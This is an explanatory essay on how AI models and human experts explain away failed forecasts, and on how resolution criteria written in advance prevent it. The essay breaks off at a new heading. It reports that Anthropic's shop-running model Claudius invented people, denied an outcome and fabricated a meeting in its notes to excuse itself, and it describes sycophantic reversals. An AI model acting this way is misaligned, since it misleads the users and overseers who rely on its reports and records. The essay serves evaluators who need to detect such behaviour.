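# Spotting post-hoc reinterpretation when an AI explains away its failed predictions

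## What counts as reinterpreting a failed prediction

A forecaster reinterprets a failed prediction when they learn that it was wrong as ordinarily read and then give its words a new meaning that the outcome doesn't contradict. People do this, and language models can too. This is hard for evaluators to identify because a forecaster who says "What I meant was..." is sometimes honestly clarifying the prediction.

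*Project Vend* (2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, did the physical work. On the afternoon of March 31st, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who did not exist. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, and Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff. Then it noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its internal notes recorded a meeting with security, which never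 took place, where it had supposedly learned that somebody had modified it to believe it was a real person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

Whether the shopkeeper in a blazer was reinterpreting a failure depends on which of five kinds of response it gave. An invented example shows the five kinds more clearly than that case does.

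### Five responses to a failed prediction

Suppose a model gives an 80% probability that a company "will release" a product by 30 June. On 30 June, only invited testers can get it. The prediction failed under the ordinary meaning of "release", which is that customers can get the product.

The verdict that a prediction failed depends on the words the model wrote, what those words meant, and what the company did. The model can accept the verdict, dispute any of these, or dispute none of them and argue about how much the failure should count against it.

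| Response | What the model might write | What it tries to move |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding | "I gave this 80% and it didn't happen." | Nothing |
| Changing the meaning | "By 'release' I meant that people outside the company would have it." | The meaning |
| Excusing the miss | "The launch was on track until a supplier failed in June." | How much the miss counts |
| Denying the outcome | "The product went on general sale on 28 June." | What happened |
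| Misreporting the earlier words | "I said the company would start testing by 30 June." | The words |

Only the second row is reinterpretation. The others matter because they look similar in conversation but call for different checks. An evaluator can refute a denial by looking at what the company actually sold, and a misreport by scrolling up. An excuse still leaves the prediction counted as a miss, so it doesn't distort the score, though it may mislead a reader about how good the forecaster is. Many of the "belief-system defences" that the psychologist Philip Tetlock found among human experts are excuses of this kind. A change of meaning is harder to check. Software companies do talk about releasing a test version, so the new reading isn't absurd, and it would be correct if the user had been asking all along when testers would get access.

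"I was only joking" also belongs in the second row. It is the extreme case, in which the AI reinterprets its earlier words as asserting nothing.

Real responses can also mix reinterpretation with excuses. A model might write that the product was technically out, since testers had it, and that the public launch had slipped by only a week. The first claim changes what the prediction meant, while the second excuses the miss, which makes little sense unless the prediction failed. An evaluator should separate the two claims before judging either.

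Claudius used at least two of the five. In Anthropic's video about the project, transcribed as Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, staff recall telling Claudius that it had not turned up as promised. Claudius denied the outcome, replying that it had been there and they had missed it. Its April Fool's explanation came afterwards. In Anthropic's written version, that explanation is an excuse, because Claudius said it had meant the promise literally and believed it, but only because someone had tampered with Claudius. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* also presents Claudius as the victim of an internal prank. Futurism, however, reported that Claudius tried to back out by saying it was all a joke. That would be a change of meaning, because it treats the promise to deliver snacks in a blazer as a joke.

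The two press versions differ by a few words but belong in different rows of the table. Anthropic's wording deserves more weight because the company had the notes. So the case was probably a denial followed by an excuse, supported by an invented meeting, though it looks at first like a textbook reinterpretation.

Even this case is open to doubt, because the model might have registered that April 1st was approaching and been producing a prank from the start. "It was a joke" would then have been an honest clarification. Anthropic rules this out, though it also admits that it doesn't know what triggered the episode. The trouble began on the afternoon of March 31st, which is early for an April Fool's joke, and the security meeting was fabricated whether or not the model was joking. Evaluators face this kind of doubt because whether an explanation is evasive or true can depend on what was going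 on in the model a day earlier.

One episode can't show how often models behave like this, and Sonnet 3.7 is now an old model. Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), reports that newer models ran the shop much better. The experiment has since grown into AI-run stores and cafes, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write* (2026) also provides counterevidence: when six recent models were told they had misjudged which text a teenager wrote, they blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions.

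### What a rereading does to the score

Forecasters use "resolution" to mean the decision about whether a prediction came true, and a forecaster's record depends on these decisions.

The usual way of scoring such a record comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to write down something other than what they believed. For yes-or-no questions the common modern form is

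Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the sum runs over all n forecasts. Lower is better. (Brier's original adds up the error on "yes" and the error on "no", so its numbers are twice as large.) Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

If the product forecast resolves as a miss, its penalty is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. If the evaluator accepts that testers count, the forecast resolves as a hit and the penalty is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, a sixteenth as large, even though neither the forecast nor what the company did has changed.

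Now suppose the model has made 50 forecasts, all at 80%, and 30 of them came true. The 30 hits add 1.2 to the total and the 20 misses add 12.8, so the average score is 14/50, or 0.28. That is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) uses the same 0.25 threshold to pick out the questions on which models fail. Then the model explains, plausibly in each case, that 10 of the 20 misses were hits if read as it intended. If we accept these explanations, the 40 hits add 1.6, the 10 misses add 6.4, and the score drops to 0.16. The model was overconfident, but it now looks perfectly calibrated, because the things it called 80% likely appear to have happened 80% of the time. Brier's paper also shows that a forecaster who gives the same probability every time does best when that probability equals the share of events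 that happen, so with 40 hits in 50, no constant forecast could score better than 0.16.

Reinterpreting a single miss as a hit yields a gain of p² − (1 − p)², which simplifies to 2p − 1. The gain is zero at 50%, 0.60 at 80%, and 0.90 at 95%. It is therefore largest on the misses where the forecaster was most confident, which are the ones an evaluator most needs to see.

Even two rereadings can noticeably improve a forecasting record. In a record of 50 forecasts at 80%, each rereading improves the average score by 0.012, so two improve it by 0.024. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports a smaller gap, 0.017 points, between the best models and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), and equates it with about a year of progress in the models. The comparison is rough, because the published scores include an adjustment for question difficulty, but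 it indicates the size of the effect.

That gap has since narrowed. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists several systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', though the human forecasts date from 2024. In a separate tournament in summer 2026, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin far too small to be significant. People now have good reason to ask models for forecasts, and therefore to care whether the models' records are real. Tournament organizers score a forecast without asking the forecaster what it meant. But a user who gets a forecast in a chat and returns to it two months later often has nobody except the model to ask what the forecast meant.

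Brier thought that his score left little room for cheating. He wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat it with unjustified certainty "is fooling nobody but himself". But his guarantee applies only to p, the number the forecaster states. It takes the outcome, o, as given, which is reasonable for rain. A forecaster who can decide afterwards what counted as rain can improve the score and mislead other people.

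A prediction that uses a phrase like "will release" leaves a lot of room for reinterpretation, while one that sets a dollar threshold leaves little. One question in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* was whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million in its first weekend. The models gave this a probability of between 72% and 99%, but the film opened at $43.1 million, so their forecasts had squared errors of between 0.52 and 0.98.

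### How a model comes to explain itself

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the preceding text and appending it. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) explains that the model keeps no internal state between interactions, so each time it rereads its instructions, the conversation so far and the latest message. This input is the model's context, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls the hard limit on its length the context window.

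In the product example, when the user returns in July and asks what "will release" meant in May, the model generates an answer from the transcript and the news that only testers had the product, rather than looking up a stored intention. Its input therefore already includes the outcome at the end of June when it writes about May.

Notes complicate things further. The shop's full history would not fit in Claudius's context window, so Anthropic gave it a tool for saving notes to check later. The invented security meeting appeared in those notes. Fabrications and true records are both just text in the context when a model reads them back.

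Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train models to do this because it improves results on hard problems (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). A chain of thought from May looks like the evidence an evaluator would want. If it includes reasoning about shops and customers, "release" presumably meant a public launch.

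A model's explanation may not be faithful, meaning it may not accurately report what produced the answer. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) collects reasons for this doubt. Models leave out factors that shaped their answers, and when researchers alter the written reasoning, the final answer often stays the same. The reasoning from May is therefore evidence of what the prediction meant, but not proof. An explanation from July is weaker evidence because the model wrote it after the outcome, in response to a question about a failure.

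Who asks the question also matters, because models tend to agree with their users whatever the evidence, a tendency called sycophancy. Claudius often did this. When one employee questioned giving staff a 25% discount even though they made up 99% of the customers, Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would end discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems arose because training the models to be helpful led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

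Sycophancy can lead a model to concede that its forecast failed or to reinterpret it, depending on what the user suggests. A user who writes "that was a miss, admit it" may get a concession, while one who writes "surely you were thinking of the testers" may get a reinterpretation that the model would not have come up with alone. Both replies are weak evidence of what the model meant in May. The shop discounts also suggest that a model can concede graciously without changing what it does next.

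### Four views of where to look

People who have worked on this problem, or on its human version, would give the evaluator different advice. Some would write resolution criteria, which are rules set before the outcome for what counts as the prediction coming true, so that nobody has to ask the model afterwards. Others would judge the explanation by whether the new reading fits the original words and the conversation around them. Those who put little trust in explanations would rather test the model, for instance by giving a fresh run of it only what it had in May and asking whether a product that only testers have counts as released. The most sceptical doubt that the prediction had a settled meaning at all. If it didn't, the July account can't be a faithful report of what the model meant or a departure from it.

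## How human experts defend failed forecasts

Psychologists were studying how people explain away failed predictions decades before language models made any. Philip Tetlock, unlike most critics of pundits, had a record of what the experts had originally said. *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) reported two studies of professional analysts of world politics. In Study 2, he went back to experts after the period covered by their five-year forecasts had ended.

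### Tetlock's four defences

The forecasts concerned three countries that seemed capable of drastic change. Specialists on the Soviet Union judged in 1988 whether the Communist Party would keep power. Specialists on South Africa judged whether white minority rule would last, and specialists on Canada judged whether Quebec would break away. After the five years were up, Tetlock reminded the experts of their original answers and asked how far they agreed with various arguments about what had happened. The reminder made it hard to protect a bad forecast by misremembering it, so experts who wanted to defend one had to find another way.

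Some experts defended failed forecasts by arguing that background conditions had changed. They said their theory of the country was sound but held only under conditions that no longer applied. For example, someone who had expected white rule to last in South Africa could say that the forecast assumed the Cold War would continue, and that its end removed a fear of communism that had helped keep the government in place.

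Other experts argued that the predicted outcome almost happened. Soviet specialists who had expected the Party to stay in power could point to August 1991, when hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within days, but it might have worked if the plotters had drunk less and been more determined.

A forecaster could also say that the outcome would happen later. Separatism was still strong in Quebec after the five years, so an expert who had expected the province to leave Canada could claim that only the date was wrong. The most sweeping defence was that forecasting proves nothing, because politics depends on so many accidents that a single result can't count for or against anyone's understanding of a country.

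Experts whose forecasts had failed agreed with these arguments much more than experts whose forecasts had come true. The table gives each group's average ratings. Higher numbers mean stronger agreement or, in the last row, more confidence.

| | Inaccurate forecasters | Accurate forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Background conditions changed | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| It almost happened (Soviet case) | 7.0 | 4.1 |
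| It will happen later | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Forecasting proves nothing | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Confidence in their own understanding afterwards | 6.5 | 6.8 |

Part of the gap between accurate and inaccurate experts is innocent. "It will happen later" hardly applies to an expert who was right, because there is no missing outcome to explain. The gap in ratings for dismissing forecasting is harder to explain that way, because politics is equally predictable for everyone. A miss is some evidence that forecasting is hard, so the inaccurate experts had a reason to move a little toward that view. But if they had always thought politics was so chaotic, they should not have made confident forecasts.

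The last row shows that experts who had been wrong about a country's fate were afterwards almost as sure that they understood the country as experts who had been right.

Both Canada and South Africa produced exceptions to this pattern. Canada shows why claiming that an outcome nearly happened can be a poor sign of defensiveness. In October 1995, Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4%. Even someone who had correctly forecast that Quebec would stay, and so had no failed forecast to defend, could agree that it had nearly left.

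Tetlock also found that the experts who most wanted simple, settled explanations were the most inclined to say they had almost been right. In Study 1, experts of the same type had tended to doubt that history could easily have gone another way when that possibility threatened their theories. This double standard is better evidence of defensiveness than any single claim to have been almost right, and an evaluator can look for it by asking a forecaster whether the forecasts that came true could easily have failed.

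Tetlock was careful not to call the defences irrational. The 1991 coup may have come close to succeeding, and nobody can rerun 1991 to find out. A good theory can also produce a bad forecast when conditions change. But experts rated these arguments far more convincing after a miss, which is a reason to check them, even though some will turn out to be sound.

### When an excuse becomes part of the forecast

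Most of these defences excuse the miss without reinterpreting the forecast's wording. An expert who says "it almost happened" accepts that it didn't. One who says "it will happen later" accepts that it hasn't happened yet, which is a miss if the forecast had a deadline. Experts who dismiss forecasting itself are disputing how much the miss should count.

The appeal to changed conditions comes closest to reinterpretation, because the expert can add the condition to the forecast afterwards. Suppose an expert wrote in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would still be in power in 1993. "It would have been, if Gorbachev hadn't weakened it" is an excuse that leaves the forecast unchanged. But if the expert says "I meant that it would be, so long as its leaders defended it," a flat prediction becomes a conditional one. Since the condition wasn't met, the forecast no longer counts as right or wrong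 in the expert's record.

Dropping a miss improves a forecaster's score less than counting it as a hit, but it still helps a lot. In the earlier example of 50 forecasts at 80%, the average Brier score was 0.28. If the forecaster cites unstated conditions to drop 10 of the 20 misses, the squared errors of the other 40 forecasts total 7.6, and the average falls to 0.19. Counting those 10 misses as hits lowered it to 0.16.

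If a forecast really depended on a condition, then failing to meet that condition should void a correct forecast as well as a wrong one. If the Party's leaders had stopped defending it and it had stayed in power anyway, the expert should have given up the credit for a correct forecast. Few people do this voluntarily. If a forecaster's unstated conditions only ever excuse misses, the forecaster is probably adding them afterwards.

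### The "15 IQ point benefit"

Tetlock's experts could at least say that they had never agreed to have their theories tested against five years of events. But in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture given late in his career, Kahneman described how he and his wife, fellow psychologist Anne Treisman, had agreed to a test and both still explained the result away.

About forty years earlier, the two had been studying a visual effect and disagreed about the role of attention in it. Kahneman would design an experiment that he thought Treisman's theory couldn't explain, and get her to agree beforehand that the result he expected would contradict it. The result would come out as he had predicted, and within minutes Treisman would find a plausible reason why it was entirely compatible with her view. Eventually she lost patience and designed a test of Kahneman's theory, and he agreed the test was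 fair. The result went against him, and he explained it away too.

Kahneman jokingly called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because each side seemed to become cleverer when a result threatened its theory. By his account, people reason forward from their theory to its implications before an experiment. If the test is a good one, nothing in the theory leads to the unwelcome result. Predicting it would take an extra assumption, which Kahneman calls a wrinkle, and it's hard to think of one before you know you need it. The opponent's theory probably does imply the result, so agreeing that the test is fair takes the least effort.

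Reconciling a theory with a result is much easier once the result is known, because the theorist only has to find something that connects the two. Similarly, most people couldn't list in advance every excuse they might need for being late, but they can usually think of one when they arrive late.

A person can accept a test, reject its result and be sincere both times. According to Kahneman, such people feel their only mistake was not seeing beforehand that the experiment wouldn't prove anything. He later promoted adversarial collaboration, in which opponents run a joint study and agree beforehand which result would count against whom. He expected that they would go back on these agreements in good faith.

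One of Kahneman's own defences came close to changing the meaning of his claim. He had claimed in print that people are more likely to kick themselves over something they did than over something they failed to do. The psychologists Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec then found that old people spend much more time regretting what they hadn't done. Kahneman answered that old people don't really kick themselves, because their regret is wistful and almost pleasant. He narrowed the claim to sharp regret after seeing evidence about regret in general.

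Still, the phrase "kick themselves" gave the narrower reading some support, because it suggests a sharp feeling. That reading also implied that old people's regrets are mild, which nobody had yet checked. Kahneman and his critics ran an experiment and found that these regrets are mostly wistful but can be intense, and he concluded that everyone had been wrong. A reinterpretation that makes a new, testable prediction deserves more patience than one that only explains away the old result.

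These are one man's recollections of a few disputes, so they aren't evidence of how common the effect is, but they do show that a clever person can accept a test in advance and still explain away a bad result.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Lee Ross and colleagues found that people can keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless, even when they have no argument for keeping it. Psychologists call this belief perseverance.

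Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, showed students 25 pairs of suicide notes and asked them to pick the genuine note in each pair. They told some students they had got 24 right and others only 10. The researchers had made up both scores and assigned them at random. They then admitted this and asked the students how well they thought they had really done. Students who had heard the high score still rated themselves above those who had heard the low one.

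In a second experiment, other students watched all this, including the admission, and they too held on to their impressions of the person they had watched. A fuller debriefing, in which the researchers described belief perseverance and how it might be affecting the students, mostly corrected the students' views of themselves.

A likely reason is that people explain a score to themselves as soon as they hear it. A student who hears "24 out of 25" may remember being good at comforting friends, and that memory remains after the score is withdrawn. Ross, Lepper, Strack and colleagues (1977) directly tested the effect of explaining in *Social Explanation and Social Expectation*. They gave people a patient's case history and asked them to write an explanation of some later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide. Then they revealed that they knew nothing about the patient's later life. People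 still thought the event they had explained was more likely than other events, even if they had known from the start that it was hypothetical.

Kahneman offered himself as another example. A chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* relied on studies of behavioural priming, including a famous one in which people walked more slowly after being made to think about old age. Later work largely discredited the studies, and he publicly retracted the chapter. Yet he couldn't name one important opinion that he had changed as a result. His view of how the mind works stayed the same, as did the confidence of Tetlock's inaccurate experts.

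### Remembering a forecast that nobody made

Knowing an outcome also changes how people read the evidence that came before it. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) had people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some weren't told how the war ended. The others were told that the British had won, that the Gurkhas had won, or that the war had ended in one of two kinds of stalemate. Fischhoff then asked everyone how likely each ending had been, given the description. Readers who weren't told the ending put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while those who were told the British had won put it at about 57%.

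Readers who received different endings to the same passage also disagreed about which of its facts mattered. When Fischhoff asked another group to answer as if they didn't know the ending, they couldn't set it aside, and they mostly didn't notice that it was influencing them.

People can misremember their own predictions as more accurate than they were. Shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975, *I Knew It Would Happen*) asked students to estimate the chances of various events, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong. Later, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. About two-thirds did this after two weeks, and more than four-fifths after three to six months.

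In a class on forecasting published by Edge, a website for talks by scientists, Tetlock describes hindsight bias as difficulty remembering one's past ignorance. He recommends imagining how events might have gone differently, which helps people recover some of the uncertainty they once felt.

A chat transcript guards against misremembered forecasts, as Tetlock's reminder did with his experts. But people can still reinterpret what the words meant. The Gurkha readers show that people can return to an unchanged text and sincerely believe that it pointed to the outcome.

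### The collapse of *When Prophecy Fails*

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in a Chicago suburb who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her group undercover, along with several paid observers.

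*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) describes a group who expected a flying saucer to rescue them from a flood predicted by their leader, Dorothy Martin. According to the book, no saucer came, and Martin then said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The believers had previously shunned publicity, but now they telephoned newspapers and looked for converts. In 1957 Leon Festinger, who co-wrote the book, published his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash with one another or with the facts, and that they relieve it by changing their beliefs or finding justifications.

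Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the period. These sources show that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. For example, the book states that none of the more than fifty recipients of an August announcement published it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*, along with plans for a book of Martin's teachings.

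Festinger and his colleagues also seem to have read similar events differently depending on when they occurred. Early in December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the book places this in a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive a first time, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book presents this as a sign of great effort to win converts.

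The researchers' notes are even more damaging on the message about the flood, because they show that Riecken, a psychologist whose theory predicted a rationalization, helped prompt it. Martin regarded him as a spiritual figure and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers didn't arrive, he pressed the group to admit that the prophecy had failed, mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. He came back and declared that all his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin brightened up at once and started writing. She wrote the message that the flood was off. Anyone who repeatedly presses a model to account for a failed forecast runs a similar risk of prompting a rationalization.

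The group later fell apart, but Martin went on teaching for decades under the name Sister Thedra. Her followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, and Kelly found no defence in them of the prophecy or of the claim that the flood had been cancelled. He concludes that Martin and her followers gave up the belief quickly. This absence is weaker evidence for his case than the documents about recruiting, because people can keep a belief without writing about it. Kelly also found no record that her chief supporters, the physician Charles Laughead and his wife Lillian, formally recanted.

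Kelly's best evidence that Martin recanted is a 1955 magazine article in which Martin said that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". Laughead suggested in the same article that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, a news report on Kelly's paper, points out that this is more complicated than admitting an error. These remarks are a clear case of reinterpretation. The message about the flood had only excused the miss by giving a reason why conditions had changed. The 1955 remarks changed the meaning of "picked up" to one that an uneventful night in Illinois couldn't contradict.

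These reinterpretations are also easy to refute, because the believers had prepared for a physical journey, not a spiritual ascent. While they waited, they practised a password, prepared stamped envelopes as passports and removed all the metal from their clothes. More than once, Martin sent them running into the backyard to board a flying saucer. A forecaster's actions before the outcome can reveal what a prediction meant better than anything the forecaster says later.

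Kelly's critics have defended the theory more than the book. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting was narrow, that Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs had deepened despite the failure, and that a flawed study does little harm to the idea of cognitive dissonance. Kelly's answer to the point about UFOs is that Festinger and his colleagues never counted general belief as what had to survive. When they discussed Christians whose date for the Second Coming had passed, they treated the sect's prediction as refuted, not Christianity.

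In QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), dissonance researchers Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones answered a *New Yorker* article on the controversy. They argue that the theory never implied that failure always strengthens belief or that the effect lasts forever. Festinger and his colleagues had listed five conditions for the effect. The Harmon-Joneses also cite thousands of later experiments, including one from 1975 in which Christians read an article indicating that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who accepted the article as true came to believe more strongly in his divinity.

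Other evidence is mixed. In a 2024 replication across many laboratories, people who wrote an essay against their own opinion shifted towards the essay's position, but contrary to the theory, having a choice about writing it made no difference. The Harmon-Joneses object that even the participants who were supposed to have little choice felt that they had some. Field studies of other groups give less support to Festinger's original account. Kelly lists a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses, none of which responded to a failed prophecy with the surge of recruiting that Festinger described, and the Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm. Cognitive dissonance may well be real, but its most famous example no longer supports it, and people abandon failed predictions more readily than Festinger's account suggests.

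### Motives and known outcomes

Cognitive dissonance explains reinterpretation as a way to relieve discomfort, but pundits have many other motives for it. In his Edge class, Tetlock lists defending past positions, claiming credit and showing loyalty to one's own side. He gives the example of Dick Morris, a Fox News commentator who predicted a surge for the presidential candidate Mitt Romney. After Romney lost, Morris said he had known the campaign was falling apart and had wanted to encourage his side. This recasts the forecast as encouragement, much as "I was only joking" would recast it as a joke. Tetlock takes the explanation as a candid admission, but we can't tell that from the explanation alone, because a pundit might rather look partisan than wrong.

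Hindsight bias can occur without a motive. Fischhoff's readers had no stake in a war between the British and the Gurkhas, yet learning the outcome changed how they read the passage about it. Wounded pride can't explain belief perseverance either, because students who were told they were bad at judging suicide notes still believed it after the researchers retracted the score, and people protecting their self-esteem would have dropped that belief first.

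The 15-point effect involves both a motive and a known outcome. Anyone who knows a result can reason back from it, but Treisman and Kahneman each always found the assumption that rescued their own theory. Their stake in the dispute determined what they looked for, and knowing the result made it easy to find. Tetlock's ratings can't separate these influences, since the experts who were wrong had both a reputation to defend and a surprise to explain.

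It is hard to know whether a language model has anything like a stake in its forecasts. The Harmon-Joneses, in QOSHE, point to a study in which ChatGPT changed its stated attitudes to fit its earlier behaviour, more so when it had a choice. They think it picked up the habit from people. But a model can reason backwards from an outcome in its context whether or not it feels any discomfort, so an evaluator doesn't have to decide whether it does.

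## The case for fixing the meaning before the outcome

In November 2010, 23 economists, investors and writers published an open letter to Ben Bernanke, then chair of the US Federal Reserve. They objected to quantitative easing, the bank's policy of buying bonds to push interest rates down. They wrote that the purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation" and that they did not think the policy would promote employment. The economist Brad DeLong reprinted the letter in *Should-Read* (2018) and complained that he knew of no signatory who had apologized.

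By 2014, inflation was low and unemployment had fallen from 9.8% to 6.1%. Reporters contacted the signatories for Bloomberg's *Fed Critics Say '10 Letter Warning Inflation Still Right* (2014), and everyone who commented stood by the letter. Jim Grant, who publishes a financial newsletter, said there was plenty of inflation, but on Wall Street rather than in shops. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, said that inflation would still rise above 2%, though he didn't know when, and that clever forecasters "never give a number and a date". The historian Niall Ferguson pointed out that the letter used the word "risk" and gave no date.

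Grant changed the meaning of "inflation". Holtz-Eakin used the defence that it will happen later. Ferguson's reply is more awkward for an evaluator, because he changed nothing. The letter does say "risk", and it gives no date. The investor Cliff Asness made the same argument, according to Uneasy Money's *Just How Infamous Was that Infamous Open Letter to Bernanke?*

Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner use the letter in *Superforecasting* (2015) to show why nobody can score a vague forecast. A forecast with no date can never fail, and Brier's formula needs a probability. Tetlock's *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious About Keeping Score?* (2016) gives 11% to 83% as the range that "risky" can cover. If inflation stays low, a forecaster who meant 11% gets a penalty of 0.01, and one who meant 83% gets a penalty of 0.69. Tetlock's research group, the Good Judgment Project, scores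 such words at the middle of their range, according to Open Philanthropy's *Revolutionizing the interviewing of alpha pundits* (2015). For "risky" that would be 47%, so the letter would score about as well as a coin toss, whatever its signatories believed.

The sentence about employment has a similar problem, though it looks firmer. Employment did recover, but the economist John Taylor, another signatory, asked Bloomberg where the evidence was that the policy had caused the recovery. The unemployment rate alone can't show that it did, because the economy might have recovered anyway.

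The letter's critics weren't neutral either. Once they knew inflation had stayed low, they treated a warning about a risk as a failed prediction. If prices had soared, the signatories would probably have claimed success, and their critics might have pointed to the word "risk".

### Why July is too late

People who want to fix meanings in advance think that nobody, including the evaluator, can be relied on to read a claim neutrally once the outcome is known. Fischhoff's readers couldn't set aside the ending of the Gurkha war even when he asked them to. An evaluator deciding in July whether "release" could have covered testers is in the same position. Trying harder to be fair is unlikely to help much, because people don't notice the bias.

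In May, by contrast, nobody knows which reading will make the forecast correct, so a model that has to specify then whether testers count can't choose the answer to fit the outcome. A broader reading is safer, but it also makes the event more likely, so the model should state a higher probability.

When a prediction could mean two things, the user can ask for a forecast of each. Suppose the model gives an 80% chance that customers will have the product by 30 June and a 95% chance that testers will. If only testers have it by then, the squared error is 0.64 for the first forecast and 0.0025 for the second. The model gets credit for its forecast about testers, but that forecast can't be used to excuse the one about customers.

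### The clairvoyance test

Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, suggested a test for whether a question's meaning is fixed enough. The forecaster imagines a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past, present and future but has no judgement. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the questioner meant. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes a question that passes as one that leaves little room for debate about who was right.

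The clairvoyant's lack of judgement matters because an intelligent friend would guess what "release" meant and answer anyway. The clairvoyant knows that 400 invited people have the product on 30 June, that nobody else can buy it, and what the chief executive will say about it in August, but still can't say whether the company has released it, because the only remaining uncertainty is what the word means. The Federal Reserve letter fails in the same way, since a list of every inflation figure for the next century wouldn't tell the clairvoyant whether there had been a risk.

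Ordinary questions are ambiguous more often than one might expect. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide for people who put questions to AI forecasters, uses the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Expansion could mean that the driverless-taxi company issues a press release, gets a testing permit or carries a paying passenger, and these could happen months apart.

### Rewriting the product forecast

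A version of the forecast that passes the test is longer and duller than the original, which was an 80% probability that the company "will release" its product by 30 June.

| Part | Wording | Argument it heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Event and threshold | Any adult in the United States can buy the product without an invitation and receive it within seven days | "Testers had it" |
| Deadline | The first such order is possible before midnight, New York time, at the end of 30 June | "It was only a week late" |
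| Source | The company's online store; if the store is down, a report by a major news agency | "It was on sale somewhere" |
| Resolver | A named colleague who sees the criteria and the source, but not the model's explanation | "I know what I meant" |
| Record | A dated copy that the model can't edit | "I never said that" |

The forecaster then decides whether each borderline outcome would count. Invited testers, advance orders for delivery in August and sales only in Canada don't count. A sale under a different product name does, and so does a sale that starts on 29 June and stops the next day. If a supplier fails in June, the forecast still stands, because the 80% was supposed to allow for such problems. This last ruling rules out the unstated conditions that Tetlock's experts tended to claim afterwards. A forecaster who wants a condition can write it in beforehand.

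No list covers every case, and people still argue about questions with written criteria. But a list made in May at least shows what the forecaster thought would and wouldn't count, which helps the resolver judge cases that aren't on it.

The fallback source is worth having because the first source can fail to provide the data. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents drafted 14,073 forecasting questions from news articles and company reports, added resolution criteria, and checked one another's work for ambiguity and for whether another agent could find the answer. After the agents also removed duplicates and questions that were too easy, 1,499 were left. An expert reviewed 100 of these and found three that nobody could properly resolve. A government shutdown had stopped the figures needed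 for one, and the sources named in the other two didn't publish the necessary data.

From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need cancelling, compared with about 8% historically at Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions. With only three cases in 100 and a margin of error that includes Metaculus's rate, this is weak evidence that their rate is lower. But it is good evidence that writing usable criteria no longer takes a specialist several hours. A user who wants a forecast from a model can ask for the criteria in the same message.

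The record has to be kept where the model can't change it. Claudius kept its own notes, and they ended up describing a meeting that never happened. A saved transcript is enough for most users, but when the stakes are higher, someone else should hold the copy.

### Precise questions about small things

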